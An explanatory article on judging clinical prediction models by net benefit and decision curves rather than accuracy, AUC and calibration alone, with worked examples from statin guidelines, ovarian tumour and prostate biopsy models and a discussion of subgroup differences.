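# Measuring the net benefit of a prediction model across subgroups: utility analysis versus accuracy and calibration metrics

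## Predicted risks, decisions and the usual measures

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a person's probability of having a disease now or of developing one within some period. Doctors use these models, such as scores for the risk of a heart attack or stroke, to decide whom to treat, scan, operate on or refer. Statisticians usually judge a model by how well its predictions fit what happened to people. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses 32 measures for this purpose. A utility analysis measures how much better off people are when doctors act on the model than when they act without it. The two approaches often favour the same model, since models that rank patients poorly or give inaccurate risks tend to lead to worse decisions. But they can disagree, and by more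 in some groups of patients than in others.

### From a score to a prescription

The 2026 cholesterol guideline from American cardiology societies relies on a score called PREVENT, which estimates a person's ten-year probability of a heart attack or stroke. The score is calculated from age, sex, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, blood pressure treatment, statin use, diabetes, smoking, body mass index and a measure of kidney function. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the guideline recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for adults without known cardiovascular disease whose risk is 5% or more. If their risk is from 3% to just under 5%, a statin is reasonable after the clinician and patient have discussed it.

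A man whose estimate is 6% is above the threshold, so his doctor offers him a statin. If the estimate is right, about 6 of 100 people like him would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years without the drug. Nobody can tell in advance which 6, so all 100 get the same offer. The drug will prevent a heart attack or stroke in some of the 6. The other 94 take it for ten years and, over that time, get only the inconvenience and the side effects, which are mostly mild. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, reports that about 16% of people on high-intensity statins have muscle pain but that the drug probably causes only 1 in 12 of those cases, or a little over 1 case per 100 people taking it.

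The risk at which the decision changes is the threshold, t. Ideally, treating and not treating are equally good for the patient at this point, but in practice guideline writers also consider other things. The American Heart Association's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026) gives two reasons for its 3% threshold on PREVENT. In trials, the benefit of statins exceeded the potential harm from a ten-year event rate of about 3%. The second reason is based on the number of people selected rather than on benefit, as a 3% threshold on PREVENT selects about as many adults as a 5% threshold did on the older equations.

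A risk threshold can only be interpreted together with the score it applies to. The American guideline's 5% threshold applies to PREVENT, while the 10% threshold at which NICE tells doctors in England to offer atorvastatin applies to QRISK3, so one cannot conclude from the percentages alone that English doctors are twice as reluctant to prescribe. In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) ran the old American equations and PREVENT on the same national survey sample of 24,199 adults. The median ten-year risk was 6.0% with the old equations and 2.5% with PREVENT. If the guideline had kept its former threshold of 7.5%, switching to PREVENT would have cut the number of adults taking or recommended a statin by 10.4 million. Lowering the threshold to 5% restored about 7.4 million of them.

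### Four outcomes and what they are worth

A threshold puts each person into one of four categories. For a preventive drug, the categories depend on what would have happened without the drug, as *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) explains for statins. Each category has a utility, a number for how good it is to be in that category. The four utilities are usually written a, b, c and d.

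The last column of the table is based on a made-up drug from *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, by Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg. They assume that the drug lowers the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% and gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect that is as bad as a heart attack. On a scale where a heart attack is 0 and avoiding one without treatment is 1, the four utilities are as follows.

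| Outcome | Who is in it | Utility | Value for the made-up drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Takes the drug; would have had a heart attack without it | a | 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 |
| False positive | Takes the drug; would not have had one anyway | b | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
| False negative | Goes without the drug; has a heart attack | c | 0 |
| True negative | Goes without the drug; has no heart attack | d | 1 |

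The word "true" in "true positive" refers only to the prediction, and nine out of ten true positives have the heart attack despite taking the drug. When someone on the drug stays well, no doctor can know whether the drug prevented a heart attack or the person would not have had one anyway, so that person cannot be classified as a true or false positive.

The threshold follows from these four numbers. A person with risk r can expect ra + (1 − r)b with treatment and rc + (1 − r)d without. Setting the two equal, and writing t for the risk at which that happens, gives

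t/(1 − t) = (d − b)/(a − c).

The top of the fraction is the harm of treating someone who did not need it, and the bottom is the benefit of treating someone who did. For the made-up drug this is 0.01/0.09, or 1 to 9, so t is 10%. For drugs that prevent the event the model predicts, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) calculates the threshold by dividing the harm of treatment by the relative risk reduction. That gives 0.01/0.10, again 10%. A drug that prevented 20% of heart attacks with the same side effects would have a threshold of 5%, so it would be worth giving to people at lower risk. The general idea goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

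Very different utilities can lead to the same threshold. For prostate biopsy, *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021) assigns utilities of 0.8 to finding a high-grade cancer, 0.95 to an unnecessary biopsy, 0.35 to missing a high-grade cancer and 1 to correctly avoiding a biopsy. The harm of an unnecessary biopsy is therefore 0.05 and the benefit of finding a cancer 0.45, so the ratio is again 1 to 9 and the threshold 10%. (The paper's printed formula has the fraction upside down, as a reader noted in the comments, but the 10% is correct.) A doctor with this threshold would do up to ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. The benefit of a true positive is five times as large here as for the made-up drug, 0.45 against 0.09, which the threshold alone doesn't show.

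Reasonable people will choose different thresholds. A man with young children may want any dangerous cancer found, even if his biopsy is very likely to be unnecessary, while an older man may dread the procedure more. NICE also allows for preferences, telling doctors not to rule out a statin for a patient whose risk is below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for one.

Treating everyone ("treat all") and treating no one ("treat none") are policies that need no model. Both are used in practice. For example, urologists have routinely biopsied every man with a high result on the blood test for prostate-specific antigen and left alone the men with a low result. A model is worth using only if it leads to better outcomes than both policies. Comparing them requires putting true and false positives on one scale, which net benefit does by giving each false positive a weight of t/(1 − t),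 where t is the risk threshold for treatment.

### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Most published evaluations rely on a few other measures. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate them with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant in women due for surgery. Their data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model classified 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours as high risk, and 20 malignant and 296 benign tumours as low risk.

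*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whose predicted risk is above the threshold, here 414 of 434, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the outcome whose predicted risk is below the threshold, here 296 of 460, or 64%. *Accuracy* is the share of all people on the correct side of the threshold, here 710 of 894, or 79%. All three change when the threshold moves.

The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, meaning how well the model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it, and it does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AUC for ADNEX was 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues stress that no AUC, however high, shows by itself that a model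 is useful.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% have or develop the outcome. ADNEX ranked the 894 women very well, but its predicted risks were too low on average. There were 23% more malignant tumours than those risks added up to.

A model's AUC can be high however poor its calibration, because the AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but a surgeon following the new probabilities would hardly ever choose the more extensive operation for cancer. For a less extreme example, suppose 1,000 people fall into three risk classes, and one score gives each class its correct risk while another gives double the correct risk.

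| People | Who go on to have a heart attack | Correct score | Doubled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | 1% | 2% |
| 300 | 18 | 6% | 12% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 60% |

Both scores rank people in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.83. With a treatment threshold of 10%, a doctor would treat 100 people using the correct score and 400 using the doubled score. The extra 300 have a real risk of 6%, at which the harm of treatment outweighs the benefit.

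*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two cardiovascular scores on 2 million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. The NICE version of the Framingham score had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the 20% risk threshold then in use, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the Framingham score would select 206.

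Accuracy counts a missed heart attack and an unnecessary prescription as equally bad. In the table, with the correct score and a 10% threshold, the doctor correctly treats 30 of the 1,000 people and correctly leaves 876 untreated, so 906 decisions are right. If the doctor treats nobody, 946 decisions are right, so judged by accuracy, treating nobody is better than using the score. Weighting the two errors equally would be correct for a threshold of 50%, but hardly anyone would wait for a risk that high before prescribing a cheap preventive drug.

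### Subgroups, prevalence and limited capacity

A subgroup is a part of the population whose members share a characteristic, such as sex, age band, ethnicity or the level of deprivation where they live. Researchers can calculate any of the measures above within a subgroup as well as for the whole population.

Subgroups often differ in prevalence, the share of people who have or will have the outcome. (For future events the strict term is incidence, but the net benefit literature tends to use "prevalence" for both.) *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, with type 2 diabetes within five years as the outcome. The outcome occurred in about 199 per 10,000 white participants, 428 per 10,000 Black participants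 and 620 per 10,000 Asian participants. White participants made up 94.3% of the cohort, so an average over the whole cohort is very nearly an average over white participants alone.

Changes to a model can therefore affect groups differently. In the statin analysis, Diao and colleagues found that the move to PREVENT with the 5% threshold reduced the share of men taking or recommended a statin by 4.0 percentage points and raised the share of women by 0.6. The share fell by 4.3 points among Black adults and 1.5 points among White adults. These changes don't show whether a group is better or worse off, which depends on how many of the people who lost a recommendation stood to benefit from the drug.

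A *capacity limit* is a cap on how many people can have a treatment, and it can push the cut-off for treatment above the threshold at which benefit and harm balance. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also built models to select people for lung cancer screening, with a threshold of 1.5% risk over six years. Just under 5% of their cohort was above it. If there are scans for only 3%, the cut-off has to rise, and some people who would on balance have gained from a scan miss out, even though scans have become no more harmful. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, by Singh, Shah and Vickers, shows how to calculate net benefit under such a cap. This is rarely a problem with statins because they are widely available, as a Stanford article on judging the usefulness of models points out.

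Suppose developers revise a risk score and keep the same threshold. Its AUC rises by 0.01 overall, and its calibration improves for white patients but gets slightly worse for Asian patients. A journal article would report all of this accurately, but a patient reading it would still not know how much the changes benefit or harm a person in each group.

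## Net benefit: expected utility per person

The four utilities a, b, c and d determine how much a person with a given risk gains or loses from treatment. A model's net benefit is the sum of these gains and losses over everyone it selects.

### What treating one person is worth

For a person with true risk r, the gain from treatment is the expected utility with it minus the expected utility without it:

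r(a − c) − (1 − r)(d − b).

The first part is the expected benefit and the second the expected harm. At the threshold t they are equal, which gives the ratio from the previous section turned upside down:

(1 − t)/t = (a − c)/(d − b).

This ratio works as an exchange rate between true and false positives. At a threshold of 10% it is 9, so one true positive offsets nine false positives. At 5% it is 19, at 20% it is 4, and at 50% the two count equally. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) compare the calculation to that of a wine importer who buys in euros, sells in dollars, and has to convert the currencies before working out the profit.

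Dividing the gain by a − c expresses it in units of one true positive. Since (d − b)/(a − c) equals t/(1 − t), the result is r − (1 − r)t/(1 − t), which simplifies to

(r − t)/(1 − t).

At a threshold of 10%, treating someone whose risk is 30% is worth 0.22 of a true positive, so treating nine such people is worth as much as treating two people certain to have the outcome. Treating someone whose risk is 6% loses 0.04 of a true positive, and treating someone with no risk loses 0.11 (one ninth).

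"True risk" here means the frequency of the outcome among people who have the same values for the model's inputs, so it depends on the population. *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the same biomarker reading means a risk of 1.6% in a population where 1% have the disease and 15.5% in one where 10% do. A person's true risk also depends on which predictors a doctor uses, and the different values can all be correct.

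The formula is positive when r is above t and negative when r is below t. Given the available information, the best policy is therefore to treat everyone whose true risk is above t and nobody else. This means a model with correct risks has the highest net benefit on average. Statisticians call a metric with this property "proper", and accuracy at a 10% threshold is not proper.

### Adding up over a population

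Let TP, FP, FN and TN be the shares of a population in the four categories. The expected utility per person is

U = a·TP + b·FP + c·FN + d·TN.

People with the outcome are either true positives or false negatives, so FN is prevalence − TP. In the same way, TN is 1 − prevalence − FP. Substituting both gives

U = (a − c)·TP − (d − b)·FP + c·prevalence + d·(1 − prevalence).

Taking a − c out of the first two terms turns the weight on false positives into t/(1 − t), and the formula becomes

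U = (a − c)·NB + (c − d)·prevalence + d, where NB = TP − FP × t/(1 − t).

NB is the net benefit. The terms (c − d)·prevalence + d are the expected utility if nobody gets treatment. They depend on how common the disease is and how bad it is to leave it untreated. No model changes either, so these terms are the same for every policy in one population and can be dropped when comparing policies there. The factor a − c is also the same for every policy, and positive, so the policy with the highest net benefit has the highest expected utility. Comparisons between groups need more care because groups can differ in prevalence and in their utilities.

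If nobody gets treatment, there are no true or false positives and the net benefit is 0. If everybody does, it is

prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t),

which equals (prevalence − t)/(1 − t). This is the one-person formula with the prevalence as the risk, since a doctor who treats everyone is in effect giving each person the average risk. Treating all beats treating none as long as the threshold is below the prevalence.

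Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model's net benefit is the share of people treated times (their event rate − t)/(1 − t). So a model beats treat none if people above the cut-off have an event rate higher than t, and beats treat all if people below it have an event rate lower than t.

As Kerr and colleagues point out, these formulas assume that treatment has the same expected benefit for everyone who would have the outcome and the same expected harm for everyone who wouldn't, whatever their predicted risk. This is often only roughly true. For example, people at high risk of a heart attack tend to be older and may have fewer years to gain from avoiding one.

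The main idea behind net benefit dates from 1884, when C. S. Peirce defined the "utility of the method" for a set of predictions as the profit from the true positives minus the loss from the false positives, averaged over all predictions (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011, *Decision curve analysis revisited*). Dividing this by the profit from one true positive gives net benefit, so only the ratio of loss to profit is needed. Pauker and Kassirer related such a ratio to a probability of disease. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, they also considered tests and derived two thresholds, one between withholding treatment and testing, the other between testing and treating immediately. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, combined these ideas by using one threshold both to classify patients and to weight the false positives. They wanted a method that needed only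 the data used to test a model, because a full decision analysis often requires collecting more.

### A more accurate model with less benefit

Suppose 400 people in a group of 2,000 will have the outcome, and the threshold is 10%. Developers replace an old model with a new one.

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Accuracy | Net benefit | Per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 300 | 540 | 68% | 0.120 | 1,200 |
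| New model | 200 | 180 | 81% | 0.090 | 900 |
| Treat all | 400 | 1,600 | 20% | 0.111 | 1,111 |
| Treat none | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The old model's 540 false positives offset 60 true positives, so its net benefit is (300 − 60)/2,000 = 0.12. The new model's 180 false positives offset 20, so its net benefit is (200 − 20)/2,000 = 0.09.

The new model raises accuracy by 13 points because it spares 360 people an unnecessary treatment and misses only 100 more cases, for 260 fewer errors. But one true positive is worth nine avoided unnecessary treatments, so sparing 360 people is worth only 40 true positives. The group therefore loses the equivalent of 60 true positives, or 300 per 10,000 people. It is now worse off than if its doctors had treated everyone without using the model.

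Hoessly's conditions show that the problem is in the untreated group. With the new model, the share of treated people who have the outcome rises from 36% to 53%, so a doctor who looked only at these patients would think the new model much better. Among untreated people, the share rises from 8.6% to 12.3%. That is above the 10% threshold, so on average these 1,620 people would be better off with treatment.

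*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example using ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, in data where 41% of the women had cancer. It estimates that 95% of women with a missed cancer would die or suffer severe harm, compared with 15% of women with a detected cancer and 5% of women who have an unnecessary operation. The benefit of a true positive is then 80 percentage points and the harm of a false positive is 5, a ratio of 16 to 1, which puts the threshold at about 6%. The cut-off that misclassifies the fewest women is 31%.

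Raising the ADNEX cut-off from 6% to 31% lowers sensitivity from 98% to 88% and raises specificity from 61% to 85%, so accuracy rises from about 76% to 86%. But with false positives weighted at one sixteenth, net benefit falls from about 3,870 to 3,550 per 10,000 women. Treating every woman as if she had cancer would give about 3,730, so the cut-off with the fewest errors is worse than not using the model, even though ADNEX ranks patients exceptionally well.

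### Converting net benefit into health outcomes

The unit of net benefit is one true positive. A net benefit of 1,200 per 10,000 people is as good as treating 1,200 people who need treatment and nobody who doesn't. The value of a true positive depends on the treatment, and multiplying net benefit by a − c converts it to the units of the utilities.

The made-up heart drug in the previous section prevents 10% of heart attacks and gives 1% of its users an equally serious side effect, so a − c is 0.09. If the 2,000 people were candidates for this drug, using the old model would prevent 1,200 × 0.09 = 108 heart attacks per 10,000 people, after subtracting the side effects. The corresponding figures would be 81 for the new model and 100 for treating everyone. Counting directly gives the same result for the old model. It puts 840 people on the drug, which prevents 30 heart attacks and causes 8.4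 serious side effects, for a net 21.6 per 2,000 people, or 108 per 10,000.

For prostate biopsy, a − c is 0.45, so the same net benefit is worth five times as much. With Wynants and colleagues' estimates, a − c is 0.80, so raising the ADNEX cut-off from 6% to 31% would lead to about 260 more deaths or cases of severe harm per 10,000 women.

When a treatment prevents the predicted event, a shortcut is to multiply net benefit by the relative risk reduction. For the heart drug, this gives 120 per 10,000 for the old model instead of 108. The shortcut is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − t) because it leaves out side effects in people who did need the drug. The error is small at the low thresholds usual in prevention, about 3% at a threshold of 3%.

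Using the model can do harm or cost money, for instance if it requires a scan. Vickers and colleagues account for this by asking how many people a doctor would test, at most, to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30, they subtract 1/30, or 333 per 10,000, from the model's net benefit. The old model in the example beats treating everyone by only 89 per 10,000. If it needed a test that doctors would do at most 100 times to find one case, the deduction would be 100 per 10,000, which is more than its lead. Sampling error alone could produce a lead of 89 per 10,000 in a group of 2,000.

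### Decision curves

Doctors and patients disagree about thresholds, so researchers calculate net benefit at many of them. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each model, a sloping line for treat all and a flat line at zero for treat none. Van Calster and colleagues recommend including a decision curve, the AUC and a calibration plot in every evaluation of a predictive model for medical use.

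The following table gives four points on each line for the example, per 10,000 people. It treats each model as a fixed yes-or-no test that selects the same people at every threshold. If a model gave risks instead, the people above the cut-off would change with the threshold, so the analyst would recount true and false positives at each one.

| Threshold | Treat all | Old model | New model | Treat none |
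|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **1,579** | 1,358 | 953 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,111 | **1,200** | 900 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | **825** | 775 | 0 |
| 30% | −1,429 | 343 | **614** | 0 |

Treating everyone is best at thresholds below about 9%, which apply to people who worry a lot about the disease and little about the treatment. The old model is best between about 9% and 22%, and the new model is best above that. The net benefit lines for treating everyone and treating no one cross at 20%, which is the prevalence.

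A curve is meant to be read vertically, by first choosing a threshold and then seeing which line is highest there. The curve can't show what the threshold should be, because it is calculated only from predicted risks and outcomes, which contain no information about how much good or harm the treatment does. Kerr and colleagues describe two mistaken ways of choosing the threshold from the curve. One is to choose the threshold with the highest net benefit, which nearly always leads to a very low threshold because the lines tend to slope downwards. The other is to choose the threshold where the model's lead over the two default policies is largest.

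Comparing the heights of a decision curve at different thresholds is also usually a mistake. A true positive counts as 1 at every threshold, but a different threshold often means a different treatment or kind of patient, for whom a true positive is worth more or less. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two osteoporosis drugs. Teriparatide has a higher risk threshold than bisphosphonates because it costs more, but it also works better. A fracture model's net benefit at the two thresholds is comparable only if the extra cost and extra effect balance, so that a true positive is worth the same with either drug. For the same reason, the area under a decision curve has no useful meaning.

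Rousson and Zumbrunn drew decision curves for 4,658 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, of whom 1,403 died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A model based on cholesterol alone beat both default policies at thresholds from about 15% to 35%. A model that also used sex, age, body mass index and blood pressure did so from about 15% to 50%, and had the higher net benefit throughout. When they fixed the larger model's cut-off at 30.6%, where sensitivity plus specificity is highest, its net benefit soon dropped below that of the default policies as the threshold moved away from 30.6%, so the fixed cut-off would have been a poor choice for a patient who wanted treatment at a risk of 15%, for example.

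### Standardized net benefit and net benefit for the untreated

The largest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, and a policy reaches it by treating everyone with the outcome and no one else. Dividing net benefit by the prevalence gives standardized net benefit, also called relative utility, which has a maximum of 100%. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, with a prevalence of 10% and a threshold of 6%, a model has a net benefit of 0.055, or 55% when standardized, and treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.043, or 43%. The model is as good as a policy that treats 55% of the people with the outcome and nobody else.

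In the group of 2,000, the standardized values are 60% for the old model, 45% for the new one and 56% for treating everyone. Within one population the order can't change, as every figure is divided by the same number. Between groups the division removes the difference in how common the disease is. A standardized net benefit of 60% means 1,200 true positives per 10,000 people at a prevalence of 20%, but only 120 at a prevalence of 2%. (Kerr and colleagues abbreviate the measure as sNB. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use the same letters for subgroup net benefit, which is something else.)

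When treating everyone is the usual practice, it is more natural to ask how many unnecessary treatments a model avoids. Net benefit for the untreated, which Rousson and Zumbrunn define, is

TN − FN × (1 − t)/t.

Net benefit can also be measured in true negatives, with treating everyone scoring 0. At a threshold of 10%, each missed case cancels out nine people correctly left untreated. The old model scores (1,060 − 900)/2,000 = 0.08, so it is as good as a policy that spares 800 of every 10,000 people an unnecessary treatment without missing a case. The new model scores −0.19, which is worse than treating everyone. In their step-by-step guide, Vickers and colleagues recommend presenting results this way for prostate biopsy. Using the model in their made-up example is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men.

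Net benefit for the treated and net benefit for the untreated always agree on which of two policies is better, but the gap between the policies is (1 − t)/t times as large on the untreated scale, or almost six times as large at a threshold of 15%. At this threshold, Rousson and Zumbrunn's two Framingham models look about equal on the usual plot and clearly different on the plot for the untreated, although the difference in utility is the same. Rousson and Zumbrunn also propose adding the two versions into an "overall net benefit" with a maximum of 1. The sum ranks policies in the same order, but it is hard to interpret because it adds true positives to true negatives, which are worth different amounts.

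### The value judgement in the threshold

One objection is that the exchange rate is subjective. Sensitivity and the AUC are calculated directly from the data, whereas net benefit also depends on someone's opinion about how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable to find one cancer. A researcher could pick a threshold that makes a model look good.

Analysts usually show net benefit over a range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold. Vickers and colleagues illustrate how a urologist might set the range for prostate biopsy. His own threshold is about 10%. He rules out anything below 5%, partly because around 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer should be higher than that. He sets the upper limit at 20% because he can't imagine many patients with a higher risk refusing a biopsy. If one policy has the highest net benefit throughout that range, there is no need to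 agree on an exact threshold.

Whether this works depends on the curves. In the same paper, a made-up study of 100 men with 25 high-grade cancers compares biopsying all of them with biopsying only those who test positive for a marker. The marker would avoid 25 of the 75 unnecessary biopsies but miss 3 cancers. The curves show that biopsying everyone is better below a threshold of about 11% and using the marker is better above it. Since 11% is well inside the range, the choice depends on the patient's preferences. A statistical model in the same example is best at every threshold from 5% to 20%, so the objection matters little for that model.

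Measures that leave out the exchange rate still depend on a judgement about it. Accuracy, for example, fixes the rate at one to one. Vickers and colleagues add that doctors who have no idea what risk would justify acting can't use the model to make decisions, so there is nothing for a net benefit analysis to evaluate.

The range of thresholds also depends on who sets it. Wynants and colleagues point out that physicians value health outcomes differently from patients, and that patients' views ultimately matter more. A range set by urologists could leave out thresholds that some of their patients would choose.

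Net benefit does not measure expected utility if the threshold was chosen without weighing benefits against harms. The American Heart Association, for example, chose its 3% statin threshold partly for the number of adults it selects. A 3% threshold implies that one true positive is worth about 32 false positives. If 3% had been chosen only for the number of adults selected, nobody would have judged that one true positive justifies 32 unnecessary prescriptions. An analyst who has only a guideline's threshold should therefore check it against the benefits and harms found in trials.

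## What a gain in discrimination is worth

Researchers who add a predictor to a model often report the improvement as a rise in AUC, for example from 0.760 to 0.785. A rise like this can be worth a lot or almost nothing, depending on the risk threshold at which doctors treat.

### The same rise in AUC at five thresholds

Suppose 20% of people will have the outcome and a model uses one predictor, such as the level of a protein in the blood. The level follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution among people with the outcome and among people without it, with the same standard deviation in both groups. Let x be a person's level in standard deviations above the average for people without the outcome, and δ the average x of people with it. Normal distributions allow exact formulas, though they are somewhat unrealistic, as *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio*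 acknowledges. With a threshold of 10%, the calculation has four steps.

1. Find δ from the AUC. If we pick one random person with the outcome and one without, the difference between their levels averages δ and has a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is therefore Φ(δ/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUC of 0.760 gives δ = 0.999, and 0.785 gives δ = 1.116.
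2. Turn levels into risks. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the outcome at level x are (0.2/0.8) × e^(δx − δ²/2). A model that gives everyone this risk is perfectly calibrated.
3. Find the level at which the risk is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. This is x = δ/2 + ln(4/9)/δ, which is −0.31 for the old model and −0.17 for the new one.
4. Find the share of each group above that level, which is Φ(δ − x) for people with the outcome and Φ(−x) for people without it. The old model selects 90.5% and 62.3%, and the new one 90.1% and 56.7%.

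Per 10,000 people, the old model has 1,810 true positives and 4,981 false positives, for a net benefit of 1,810 − 4,981/9 = 1,257. The new model has 1,801 and 4,535, for a net benefit of 1,297. The new model has 9 fewer true positives, but 446 people avoid an unnecessary treatment, which is worth 49.5 true positives, so the net benefit rises by 40 per 10,000.

Repeating the steps for other thresholds gives the following net benefits per 10,000 people.

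| Threshold | Better default policy | AUC 0.760 | AUC 0.785 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,836.7 (treat all) | 1,837.7 | 1,839.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1,111 (treat all) | 1,257 | 1,297 | 40 |
| 20% | 0 (either) | 765 | 846 | 81 |
| 30% | 0 (treat none) | 456 | 549 | 93 |
| 50% | 0 (treat none) | 138 | 207 | 69 |

At a threshold of 2%, almost everyone should be treated whichever model the doctor uses. The new model leaves 372 of 10,000 people untreated and the old one 181. About 1.4% of the 372 will have the outcome, which is so close to 2% that treating them would do very little harm. A true positive may be worth more at one threshold than at another, but it would have to be worth almost 60 times as much at 2% as at 20% for the new model's gain to be equally valuable at both.

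The gain in net benefit also depends on how common the outcome is. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* reports that the gain from an added predictor is largest when the average risk is about equal to the threshold, and shrinks towards zero on either side. In the example, with a threshold of 10%, the same rise in AUC raises net benefit by 41 per 10,000 in a group with a prevalence of 10%, but by only 5 per 10,000 in a group with a prevalence of 2%.

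Dividing 10,000 by the gain gives the number of people who must have the new predictor measured for each extra true positive. This is 123 at a threshold of 20%, 248 at 10% and about 7,100 at 2%. *How to interpret a small increase in AUC* (Baker, Schuit and colleagues, 2014) reports 68 to 124 women, depending on the threshold, for markers recorded during labour that help predict an emergency operative delivery. It judges this acceptable because recording the markers is not invasive. *Simple Decision-Analytic Functions of the AUC* (Baker, 2018) approximates the smallest such number from the AUC, so that analysts can rule out a predictor that would not be worth measuring even in that many people.

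The gains differ so much because the AUC averages sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, while a doctor with a given threshold works at only one of them. With the new model, a doctor whose threshold is 20% treats 29% of the people without the outcome, and one whose threshold is 2% treats 95% of them. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* points out that much of the AUC comes from the part of the curve where specificity is too low for a useful screening test.

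### The Brier score and log loss as averages over thresholds

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if not. For a person with a predicted risk of 30%, the squared difference is 0.49 if the outcome happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. *Log loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. For the same person, −ln(p) is 1.20 if the outcome happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower is better for both.

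Neither formula includes a term for treatment, but both are averages of the harm from wrong decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains this by building on results from the 1960s, and measures the harm as regret. At a threshold of c, an unnecessary treatment has a regret of c and a missed case a regret of 1 − c, so the ratio between them is the usual c/(1 − c). Net benefit is the prevalence minus regret/(1 − c), so at any one threshold the model with the lowest regret has the highest net benefit.

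Suppose the person with a predicted risk of 30% does not have the outcome. Doctors with thresholds below 30% would treat this person unnecessarily. Adding up their regret over all thresholds from 0 to 0.3 gives 0.3²/2 = 0.045, exactly half the squared error of 0.09. If the person does have the outcome, the doctors with thresholds above 30% are wrong, and their regret adds up to 0.7²/2 = 0.245, half of 0.49. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret over thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%. (The main theorem in the paper leaves out the factor of 2, which is in the appendix. It doesn't affect which model is better.)

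Log loss adds up the same regret but weights a threshold of c by 1/(c(1 − c)). The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, 11 at 10% and 101 at 1%, so log loss gives more weight to decisions where one error is far worse than the other.

David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, the AUC is also an average of regret over thresholds. The weight of each threshold depends on how many people the model places at that risk. In the example, the old model gives only 1.8% of people a risk below 2%, so thresholds that low hardly count towards its AUC. Flores and colleagues object that the relative importance of a missed cancer and an unnecessary treatment then depends on the spread of a model's predictions rather than on how bad each error is.

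### Leaving out thresholds that nobody uses

Half the weight in the Brier score falls on thresholds above 50%. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries agreed on 5% to 40% as the range of reasonable thresholds, so 65% of the weight would fall outside that range.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) shows how badly this can mislead, using an example in which 20% of patients having cancer surgery have cancer in nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does little harm and leaving cancer in them leads to a recurrence, so a low threshold for removing them is appropriate. One test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. Both have an AUC of 0.725. The last column of the table gives the version of the Brier score that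 Flores and colleagues propose in reply.

| Policy | Brier score | Net benefit per 10,000 at 5% | At 10% | At 20% | Brier score for 5% to 20% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 1,689 | 1,456 | 900 | 0.12 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 979 | 956 | 900 | 0.18 |
| Treat all | 0.80 | 1,579 | 1,111 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Treat none | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

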